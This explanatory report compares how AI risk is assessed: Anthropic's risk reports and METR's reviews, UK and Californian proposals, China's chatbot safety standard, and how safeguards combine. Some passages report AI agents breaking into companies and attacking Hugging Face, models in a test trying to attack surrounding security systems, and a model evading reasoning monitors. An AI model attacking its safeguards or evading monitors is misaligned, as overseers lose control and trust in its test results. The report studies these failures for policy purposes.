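Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the same report, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

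An estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are switched on. During those 11 months, the filters could have done very well in a safeguard test, but the result would have been irrelevant to the contractors' conversations. Under the European Code, developers are asked to compare the risk with and without safeguards, which would at least show how much depends on the filters working.

### What outside reviewers found

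METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports several times in 2026, and has mostly agreed with their conclusions but criticised the evidence for them. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion.

METR criticised a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model, citing the small sample, the wording and the coarse choice of answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even a well-worded survey can't rule out much if it is small. If 15 people all answer no, up to 18% of similar staff might still answer yes, at 95% confidence.

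METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. A regulator that read only the conclusion would have got the right answer, but because the report argued for it poorly, the regulator would have had no reason to expect Anthropic's next conclusion to be right.

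In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models well behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

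The reason for a low risk rating affects how long anyone should rely on it. If the risk is low because safeguards work, they may still be enough for a somewhat more capable model. But the rating could be out of date at the next release if it is low only because the current model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR estimated in November that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a six-month reporting cycle could cover more than one doubling.

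In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. But they suggest that a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when the company wrote it.

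### Can a company's chosen reviewer be independent?

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed while the company reviewed their work. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators wider access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of them continuing access similar to an employee's.

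In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

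METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. But if METR had concluded in October that the risk was unacceptably high, it couldn't have made Anthropic act. Anthropic also had the contractual right to keep the review private, whereas a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's permission to report a problem.

### The November 2026 proposals

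The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants to give the state more of this authority. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy. Britain has no law specifically for the most advanced models, and AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guaranteed access to a model before release. No one is required to act if AISI judges a model to be riskier than its developer does.

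The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what harms and risks are acceptable. It also calls for legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and powers to restrict or stop a release. It recommends stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

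A publicly chosen risk threshold would change the European procedure more than the other proposals would. Under the Code, the developer both estimates the risk and decides how much is acceptable, so it can accommodate a high estimate by raising the threshold. If Parliament set the threshold, the developer would have to defend only its estimate, and critics would know what the developer had to prove.

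A precise legal limit on harm doesn't help much when the estimate of harm is vague. If the limit fell inside a range as wide as the one in the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, the regulator would also have to specify how confident a developer must be that the harm is below the limit. Requiring 95% confidence might block almost any powerful model, while requiring only that the most likely figure be below the limit would not account for the worst outcomes.

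British powers would also have a limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A power to stop releases could keep a service out of Britain, but it wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against British companies. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety.

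Singer and colleagues are more cautious about new limits. They regard SB 53 as a first step, and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster than regulators can assess them.

The two proposals disagree more about what governments already know than about the goal. The committee thinks the recent break-ins by AI agents justify binding powers now. Singer and colleagues also take those incidents seriously, but give more weight to learning from disclosures before setting the details in law. Their approach works only if the disclosures contain evidence that somebody can check, and the SaferAI ratings suggest that many published frameworks lack such evidence.

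### Cost and secrecy

Cost is one of two practical reasons for developers to resist more thorough assessment. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and covered only novices and one kind of danger. If a full set of such studies cost $5 million for each major model, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California's law, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million in revenue.

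The revenue threshold protects small companies from this expense, but it could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Under the Code of Practice, small developers still have to manage the risk, but they can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help in arranging outside monitoring. Developers can also share test methods and equipment. This would save money, but if they all relied on the same test, a flaw in it could cause them all to overlook the same risks.

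Secrecy is harder to deal with because the most informative evidence may also be the most valuable to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning behind them.

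Anthropic's reason has some merit. If faster AI progress increases the danger, publishing a method for speeding it up could raise the risk that the assessment was supposed to reduce. Details of a successful test for biological weapons could be dangerous for similar reasons. But a company can also use confidentiality to withhold facts that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind of information was withheld.

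The Code of Practice has developers send the AI Office unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions, and publish a shorter version where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. This protects trade secrets while giving at least one public body the full text. It works only if the AI Office has people who can interpret the reports. Even METR, which saw the unredacted evidence at Anthropic, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

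## How does China's safety assessment decide whether a service may launch?

In China, a company usually needs the regulator's acceptance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. It first tests the chatbot against a national standard with fixed pass marks, then gives officials access to run their own tests. If the officials object to the chatbot's answers, the company has to adjust the model and try again. For advanced models, European and American regulators leave more of this judgement to the developer.

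### From a filing after launch to a test before it

A company whose online service could shape public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people must file information about its algorithm with the government and carry out a safety assessment. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, traces both duties to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 27 required the safety assessment, and Article 24 required the company to file within ten working days after starting the service, so it could launch before filing.

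China repeated both duties in its rules on deepfakes and again in Article 17 of its 2023 rules on generative AI. The wording hardly changed, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began to apply it very differently. The CAC kept the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and added a much harder procedure for generative AI models that the public can use. Companies now set up test accounts for officials, who may ask for several rounds of retraining before they accept the model.

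Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed that many companies only have to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's own interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. The lawyers also said the process kept changing and could differ between companies.

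Nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 about 45% of China's 305 known models had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. More than 700 models had registered by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing (2026), a business advice site.

A company that builds a service on someone else's registered model follows a third procedure. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, calls this "registration" and distinguishes it from filing a new model. Officials presumably want to avoid testing the same model twice, though the new service may have different users, instructions and tools.

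The guide also lists the documents for an ordinary algorithm filing, including the company's report assessing its own algorithm's safety and a description of how the company meets its responsibility for that safety.

### What the standard tests

The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, so companies aren't automatically bound to follow it. But China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law.

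The first group of checks covers training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't collect from that source. It takes another sample after collection and applies the same limit, then filters all the data before training.

The second group covers the model. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk, with a minimum number for each.

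| Kind of risk | Number of kinds | Minimum questions for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including harm to health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless content in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
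| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company decides how to distribute the remaining 870 questions. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It must update all three banks at least once a month.

People and software then check samples of the data and the answers.

| What they check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
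|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
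| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks in the table and the sizes of the samples and question banks are in an appendix of reference methods, so they carry less formal weight.

To pass, a model can wrongly answer no more than 15 of 300 forbidden questions and wrongly refuse no more than 15 of 300 acceptable ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden questions but fail the other test. The acceptable questions also cover subjects close to the forbidden ones, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by blocking every question that mentions Chinese politics.

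The 90% mark applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any further processing. It allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a slightly worse model could still pass by luck. Filters may stop many of the unacceptable answers from reaching users, so the finished system could do considerably better.

A company could also inflate its score. It writes its own questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the company trained the model on the same questions it later used for the official score, the model might do well on those and badly on new ones. The monthly updates help, and so do the officials' tests if the officials bring questions the company hasn't seen.

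The third group of checks covers safety measures in the service. The company has to detect illegal requests, suspend users who keep making them, and handle complaints. It needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. If it trains on what users type, users must be able to opt out easily, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Assessors check most of these items by reading documents, interviewing staff and trying the service, and mark each one compliant or non-compliant.

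The company must also repeat its own safety assessment after important updates. If a Chinese developer had released an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users, and had recognised it as important, it would have had to repeat the assessment. Flattery is not one of the 31 risks, so the repeated assessment might well have missed the problem.

### Algorithms that don't generate text

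China has a broader standard, GB/T 42888-2023, that also covers algorithms a bank of chatbot questions can't test, such as those that choose videos or assign deliveries to drivers. It took effect in March 2024. The publisher's summary, Code of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), lists five types of algorithm, which generate content, personalise it, rank it, search or filter it, or make scheduling decisions.

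This standard sets different requirements and assessment methods for the algorithm as a technology and for the service that uses it. For instance, a company that licenses a ranking algorithm to an online shop is a technology provider, and the shop is a service provider. The standard covers an algorithm's whole life, from design and testing through use and upgrades to retirement, and sets out an assessment process that ends with a report. Providers can use the standard to assess themselves, and regulators can use it as a reference.

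### Where risk enters the assessment

The first judgement of risk is in the scope of the rules, which cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. That power is a rough measure of a service's reach and of one kind of severity, but a poor measure of other kinds. A tool that helped a few hospitals choose drug doses might not have to pass the launch test, even though a wrong dose can kill, because it would have little effect on public opinion. Other laws could still apply to it.

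The generative AI standard also requires protections "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario" in fields such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. It gives no method for measuring that level, and it sets the same pass marks for a medical chatbot as for one that writes poems.

According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), ethics rules from March 2026 require outside experts to review three kinds of high-risk AI work: systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health, algorithms that can steer public thinking, and highly autonomous systems in safety-sensitive settings. A company can skip this review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

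### User numbers and AI companions

China's rules on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, link safety assessment more closely to risk. They cover services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They do not cover customer service bots or work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

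A company must assess its service and send a report to the provincial CAC office before launching it or adding human-like features. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A possible threat to national security or the public interest also requires an assessment.

The threshold of 100,000 is low compared with the 45 million monthly users at which Europe's strictest platform rules begin. A low threshold makes sense for a service that people may use for hours a day when they are lonely or distressed. It also gives the company a reason to reassess the service once it has real users.

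City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the rules, lists what the assessment must cover. The company reports how it handles training data, how it identifies users in an extreme state and intervenes, and how it protects children and older people. It also reports the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service.

With these figures an assessor could estimate risk as well as test safeguards. Suppose one user in 1,000 mentions suicide in a given month, and the company's software misses a tenth of these cases. It would miss ten people a month if the service had 100,000 users, and 100 if it had a million. If the assessor also knew that most of them were teenagers, the company could start by improving how the software detects teenagers who mention suicide.

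The rules require the company to report the information needed for such a calculation, but the published list doesn't include the calculation itself. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for defining vulnerable groups too simply and propose taking users' mental condition into account. They also want a risk evaluation at the start, so that companies move from formal compliance to protections that suit the service.

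Provincial officials review the reports in writing every year and can inspect a company that has failed to do an assessment. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. The app store check is probably a stronger incentive than the fines, because a company that can't get into an app store loses most of its potential customers. The fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has damaged someone's health.

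### Five levels of risk

In September 2025 TC260, the committee that also produced the generative AI standard, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as non-binding guidance. The framework grades an AI system's risk by the setting in which it is used, its level of intelligence and its scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

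The setting affects how bad a mistake could be, scale affects how many people it could reach, and intelligence affects what the system could do. Someone still has to decide how much each factor counts. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the grading system "relatively high-level" and explain that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt it.

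The framework also covers risks that are not among the 31 in the generative AI standard. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it discusses loss of human control over advanced systems. It proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building "circuit breakers" for emergencies.

TC260 began turning the grading system into a formal standard within days and released a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, assessors would first classify an application by its setting, its task and the system's abilities, then grade it by the probability and severity of harm. That second step makes the grading system the clearest example of a risk assessment in the Chinese system.

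The draft's overall grade is the highest level that applies to any single risk. For example, an app that controls factory robots would be graded "major" if it had a major risk of injuring workers, even if its risk of spreading false information were low. Under the generative AI standard, by contrast, a model's good answers on one subject can make up for its bad answers on another.

### Jia Kai's three models

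The Chinese assessment could have taken a different form. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai, a public administration scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compares three models for assessing algorithms. Jia was writing about the February 2024 technical document on which TC260 based the present standard. The standard's drafters include a Jia Kai, and the university is one of the drafting organisations, so Jia's view may not be independent.

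One model is the environmental impact assessment, which many countries have required since the 1960s and 1970s. The developer of a dam, for example, studies the likely damage, in more depth when it is larger, consults the public and compares alternatives. For an algorithm, a company might have to show why it chose automated screening of job applicants over human screening. Jia thinks this could be too burdensome, and that full publication could expose trade secrets and create new risks.

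The EU's data protection impact assessment requires less openness. A company checks whether its use of personal data needs an assessment, studies the risks, consults the people concerned and discusses remedies with the regulator. It doesn't have to compare alternatives or publish the result. Companies may cooperate more willingly if their secrets are protected, but Jia warns that without public scrutiny a regulator could become too close to the companies it supervises.

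The last model is a checklist, and Jia's example is Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions. Everyone answers the same questions, so officials can compare systems. But a list may leave out important problems, and people who only fill in prepared answers may learn little about new ones. This is a serious drawback for Jia, who thinks a main purpose of these assessments is to build knowledge of how algorithms go wrong.

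Jia considers the Chinese approach closest to the checklist, because companies or outside assessors work through requirements that officials set in advance. Jia accepts a list despite its faults because nobody yet knows much about assessing algorithms. Companies left entirely to themselves might not learn anything useful, but a list at least gets them started and can improve with experience.

The Chinese list resembles Canada's questionnaire mainly in form. Canadian officials use the questionnaire to decide how carefully to check a system, while the Chinese list consists of the checks themselves. A government could sensibly use both, choosing the pass mark with a questionnaire and then testing whether the system meets it.

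Jia also notes that the document had assessors mark each item "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable", but didn't say whether a single failure should block a launch, lead to a deadline for repairs, or simply be recorded. Jia asks how the results should connect with algorithm filing and risk grades, and how to judge whether a company's self-assessment is valid.

According to Bit Wise, a chatbot company that fails the assessment can adjust its model and try again. But the CAC hasn't published what its own testers ask or how they weigh a failed item, so a company that has met every mark in the standard still can't be sure it will be allowed to launch.

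### Clear targets and narrow tests

With fixed pass marks, a developer knows before it starts what score it needs, and two assessors can check each other's work. The tests are also fairly cheap. China Briefing reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for outside help with a generative AI filing, a tiny fraction of the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

A pass mark also avoids estimates that nobody knows how to make. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, acknowledges that companies find impact assessments hard to carry out. One example it gives is estimating the probability that someone will use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. A reliable figure might take years to produce, but a regulator can at least count bad answers in the meantime.

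How long the assessment takes is less certain. The question-bank tests should be quick, but repeated rounds of changes delay some companies. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting thorough checks to high-risk models.

The main criticism is that the system concentrates on political content. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and the people interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that officials' tests put content first. The standard is somewhat broader, since only eight of its 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", and those eight include terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism.

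The assessment's bigger gap is that it doesn't test the limits of what a model can do, such as whether it could take over a company's network. All 31 risks concern the content of training data or answers, and the list doesn't name hacking or help with biological weapons. An AI agent could answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still break into a real company, as several American models did in 2026.

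Accuracy gets less attention too. The standard requires developers to take technical measures to improve it, but sets a pass mark only indirectly, by counting seriously inaccurate answers from sensitive services, such as medical ones, as failures. In CAICT's tests, language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs.

The score also barely reflects how severe a failure is. An answer that reveals a trade secret counts the same as one that encourages someone to stop taking essential medicine. The minimum question numbers make this worse, because a bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about harm to people's physical or mental health. A model could fail all 20 and still score about 99% overall.

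Regulators could solve this and still keep fixed marks by setting a separate mark for each kind of risk, with a stricter one where a bad answer could kill someone. They could also use the draft risk grades to decide which services need the stricter marks, which would answer one of Jia's questions. That may take a while, because Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) lists the draft as open for comment until 13 September 2027.

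Outsiders have little information they can use to press for such changes. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the legal status of algorithm filing is disputed, companies can't tell exactly what they have to file, and the government discloses too little. If the CAC published each model's scores on the 31 risks, including scores for models it sent back for changes, researchers could check whether the models with the best scores later cause the fewest problems.

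## Which mitigation does each kind of finding call for?

Expected harm is a product of several factors, so a mitigation works by reducing at least one of them: the hazard, exposure to it, the chance that a failure causes harm, or the severity of the harm. A safety assessment mainly shows whether the hazard needs to be reduced and whether the existing safeguards work. A risk assessment helps show which of the other factors is worth reducing.

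| Part of the risk | Examples of mitigations | Finding that calls for them |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Filtering training data, retraining, removing a capability or a tool | The model often fails, behaves badly or has a dangerous ability |
| Exposure | Identity checks, staged release, narrower use | The developer can't remove the hazard, or doesn't know how some groups would use the model |
| Chance that a failure becomes harm | Output filters, human review, monitoring | Someone or something could catch the failure in time |
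| Severity | Incident response, patching, stronger defences in society | Some failures will probably get past every other measure |

These groups overlap. When a company patches its software, for example, attackers succeed less often and also do less damage when they get in.

Retraining is a good response to behaviour that nobody wants. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to respect security restrictions, never did. The improvement is probably real, but the result would be the same if Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

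A dangerous ability is harder to remove because it is often also useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that knew nothing about toxins would be of little help in finding such a drug.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning" to try to remove an ability from a finished model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports experts' doubts that filtering is worth the work it takes, since it may make the model worse in general, and that unlearning lasts, since people may be able to recover the ability.

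If the hazard stays in the model, the developer can limit who uses it. This lowers the total harm but usually not the risk to each remaining user. If the public medication app accepted only 10,000 questions a month instead of 40,000, it would cause one serious injury every four months instead of one a month, but each person who asked would face the same risk. Limiting use can lower both the total harm and the risk per user if it excludes the people most at risk, such as parents asking about doses for small children.

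### Design, protect, then inform

Safety engineers have a standard order of preference for mitigations. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the version in the international standard for medical devices. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, for example by making it impossible to touch a high-voltage part. If that isn't possible, it should add protection, such as a cover or an alarm. It should turn to warnings, instructions and training only if protection doesn't reduce the risk enough.

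The AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, control the risks they can't eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must supply this information however good the design is, so a warning can't replace the other measures.

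For the medication chatbot, designing the hazard out could mean having the software copy doses from an official reference instead of letting the model write them. A filter or a pharmacist's check would be protection, and a message telling people to ask a pharmacist before changing a dose would be information. The message is the cheapest option, but it works only if people follow it. If it stopped one in five of the people who would otherwise act on an unsafe answer, the public app would still cause 0.8 serious injuries a month.

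According to BSI, the manufacturer then has to check that each measure works and doesn't create a new risk, such as an outdated reference giving everyone the same wrong dose. It also estimates the residual risk. If that is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it has to change the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon it.

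The AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Both conditions matter because small risks add up. Ten hazards that each caused 0.05 serious injuries a month would together cause 0.5.

This order is harder to follow for a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities are also the reason people want it. Its developer will often leave the hazard in place and rely on several protections at once, so the developer needs to know how well they work together.

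### How much two safeguards reduce the risk

An engineer can work backwards from a tolerable risk to the performance a safeguard needs. Khlaaf describes how engineers of safety-critical systems set a target for a safeguard's "probability of failure on demand", the chance that it fails when needed. If the limit for the public medication app were 0.05 serious injuries a month, a single safeguard would have to stop 95% of the unsafe answers.

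Two weaker measures could together meet the same limit. Halving the chatbot's failure rate would cut injuries from 1 a month to 0.5, and a check that catches 90% of unsafe answers would cut them from 1 to 0.1. Using both would cut them to 0.05 if their effects are independent.

| Mitigation | Unsafe answers that reach users each month | Serious injuries a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 |
| Retraining halves the failure rate | 100 | 0.5 |
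| A check catches 90% of unsafe answers | 20 | 0.1 |
| Both, with independent effects | 10 | 0.05 |
| Both, but retraining removes only errors the check would have caught | 20 | 0.1 |
| Both, and retraining removes every error the check would have missed | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that the check still catches 90% of the errors left after retraining. This may well be false, because obvious errors are often the easiest both to train away and to catch. Before retraining, the check misses 20 of the 200 unsafe answers. If retraining removes 100 of the other 180, the same 20 still get through, and the company has paid for retraining that prevents no more injuries. It would do better to collect the errors that the check misses and retrain the model on those.

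A pharmacist who sees half as many errors may also read less carefully. If the share caught fell from 90% to 80%, injuries would go back up to 0.1 a month. Khlaaf warns that a "human in the loop" can obscure risks when nobody has specified what that person is supposed to do. Even at two minutes each, checking 40,000 answers a month would take eight or nine full-time pharmacists, and because of that cost the company would probably want to use software instead.

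If that software is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

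A small shared weakness can matter more than all the separate ones. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes the chance that a common cause defeats two barriers, q_c, from the chances that each fails for its own reasons, q₁ and q₂. The chance that both fail is then:

q_c + (1 − q_c) × q₁ × q₂

Suppose the app has two automatic checks that each miss 10% of unsafe answers. If the checks are independent, only 1% of unsafe answers get past both. But if both use the same outdated drug list, and this alone makes them both miss the same 5%, about 5.3% get past both in total. Improving other parts of either check would barely reduce that figure. The paper recommends barriers that work in different ways, which for the app could mean comparing each dose with an official database and having a pharmacist read the riskiest answers.

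In an extreme example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions. The paper compares seven techniques for making models behave well and tentatively concludes, from theory rather than experiments, that many of them share ways of failing. A fairly unreliable safeguard can therefore be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different conditions from the rest.

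### Four combinations of hazard and exposure

A developer needs both assessments to decide which measures to put first.

| | Little exposure | Wide exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous model | Contain the model, protect its weights, and vet and monitor the few users | Combine safeguards that fail in different ways, and withhold the most dangerous functions |
| Good test results | Give basic instructions, collect error reports, and reassess if use grows | Release gradually, monitor for rare failures, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly |

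A hazardous model with few users can still do a lot of damage if it escapes or someone steals it. Exposure includes everything the model can reach, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Filters on the public's questions would not have helped in that case. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened network isolation and monitoring, and it didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

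OpenAI gave a hazardous model wide exposure when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It combined trained refusals, filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to approved users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a weakness in the monitoring, which partly relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Safeguards that don't depend on the model's reasoning, such as limits on what it can access, are therefore more important.

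Good test results are less reassuring when many people use the product. Suppose retraining cut the medication chatbot's failure rate tenfold, to 0.05%, but the app grew to four million questions a month. The chatbot would then cause ten serious injuries a month instead of one. The developer would need ways to find rare failures and stop them quickly, such as studying real conversations and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

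When a system has good results and little exposure, a developer can easily spend too much on protection. Even a perfect extra filter on the hospital version of the chatbot would prevent only about one serious injury in eight years. Staff training and an easy way to report errors would probably do more good for the money. The hospital should reassess the tool before giving it to patients at home, because a pharmacist would no longer check the answers. Training and error reporting alone would not be enough for software that could kill many people with one mistake, such as a chemical plant's control system, even if few people use it.

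### Restricted access to the Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos models are a clear recent case of a developer reducing exposure because it couldn't remove the hazard without also removing much of the benefit. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

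The partners were also supposed to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available, to reduce the damage future attackers could do. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A patch for such a flaw protects everyone who installs it, even from attackers using another company's model with no safeguards.

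In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was for approved organisations and did not have the hacking filters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme for these organisations had grown that month from about 50 members to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. If each organisation gave 50 people access, 10,000 people could use the less restricted model. If criminals took over one in 1,000 of those people's accounts each year, they would gain ten accounts a year.

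Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which have been in place since October. Individuals can apply for the lowest level, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware, but must show a government photo ID. The middle level is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 users each. The highest level covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants for the two higher levels must attest that they use background checks and phishing-resistant logins, which should make dishonest employees and stolen accounts less likely.

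These checks don't measure what an approved user could do with the filters off. In October, the research organisation GovAI observed in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that evaluations of biological risk had mostly covered ordinary public releases. It recommends also evaluating trusted-access programmes and deciding in advance how to respond when a model reaches each capability threshold.

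Restricted access also gives AI companies a lot of power over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how these companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A small hospital that does not get access may face the same attackers as a bank that has it.

### Acting before the tests give an answer

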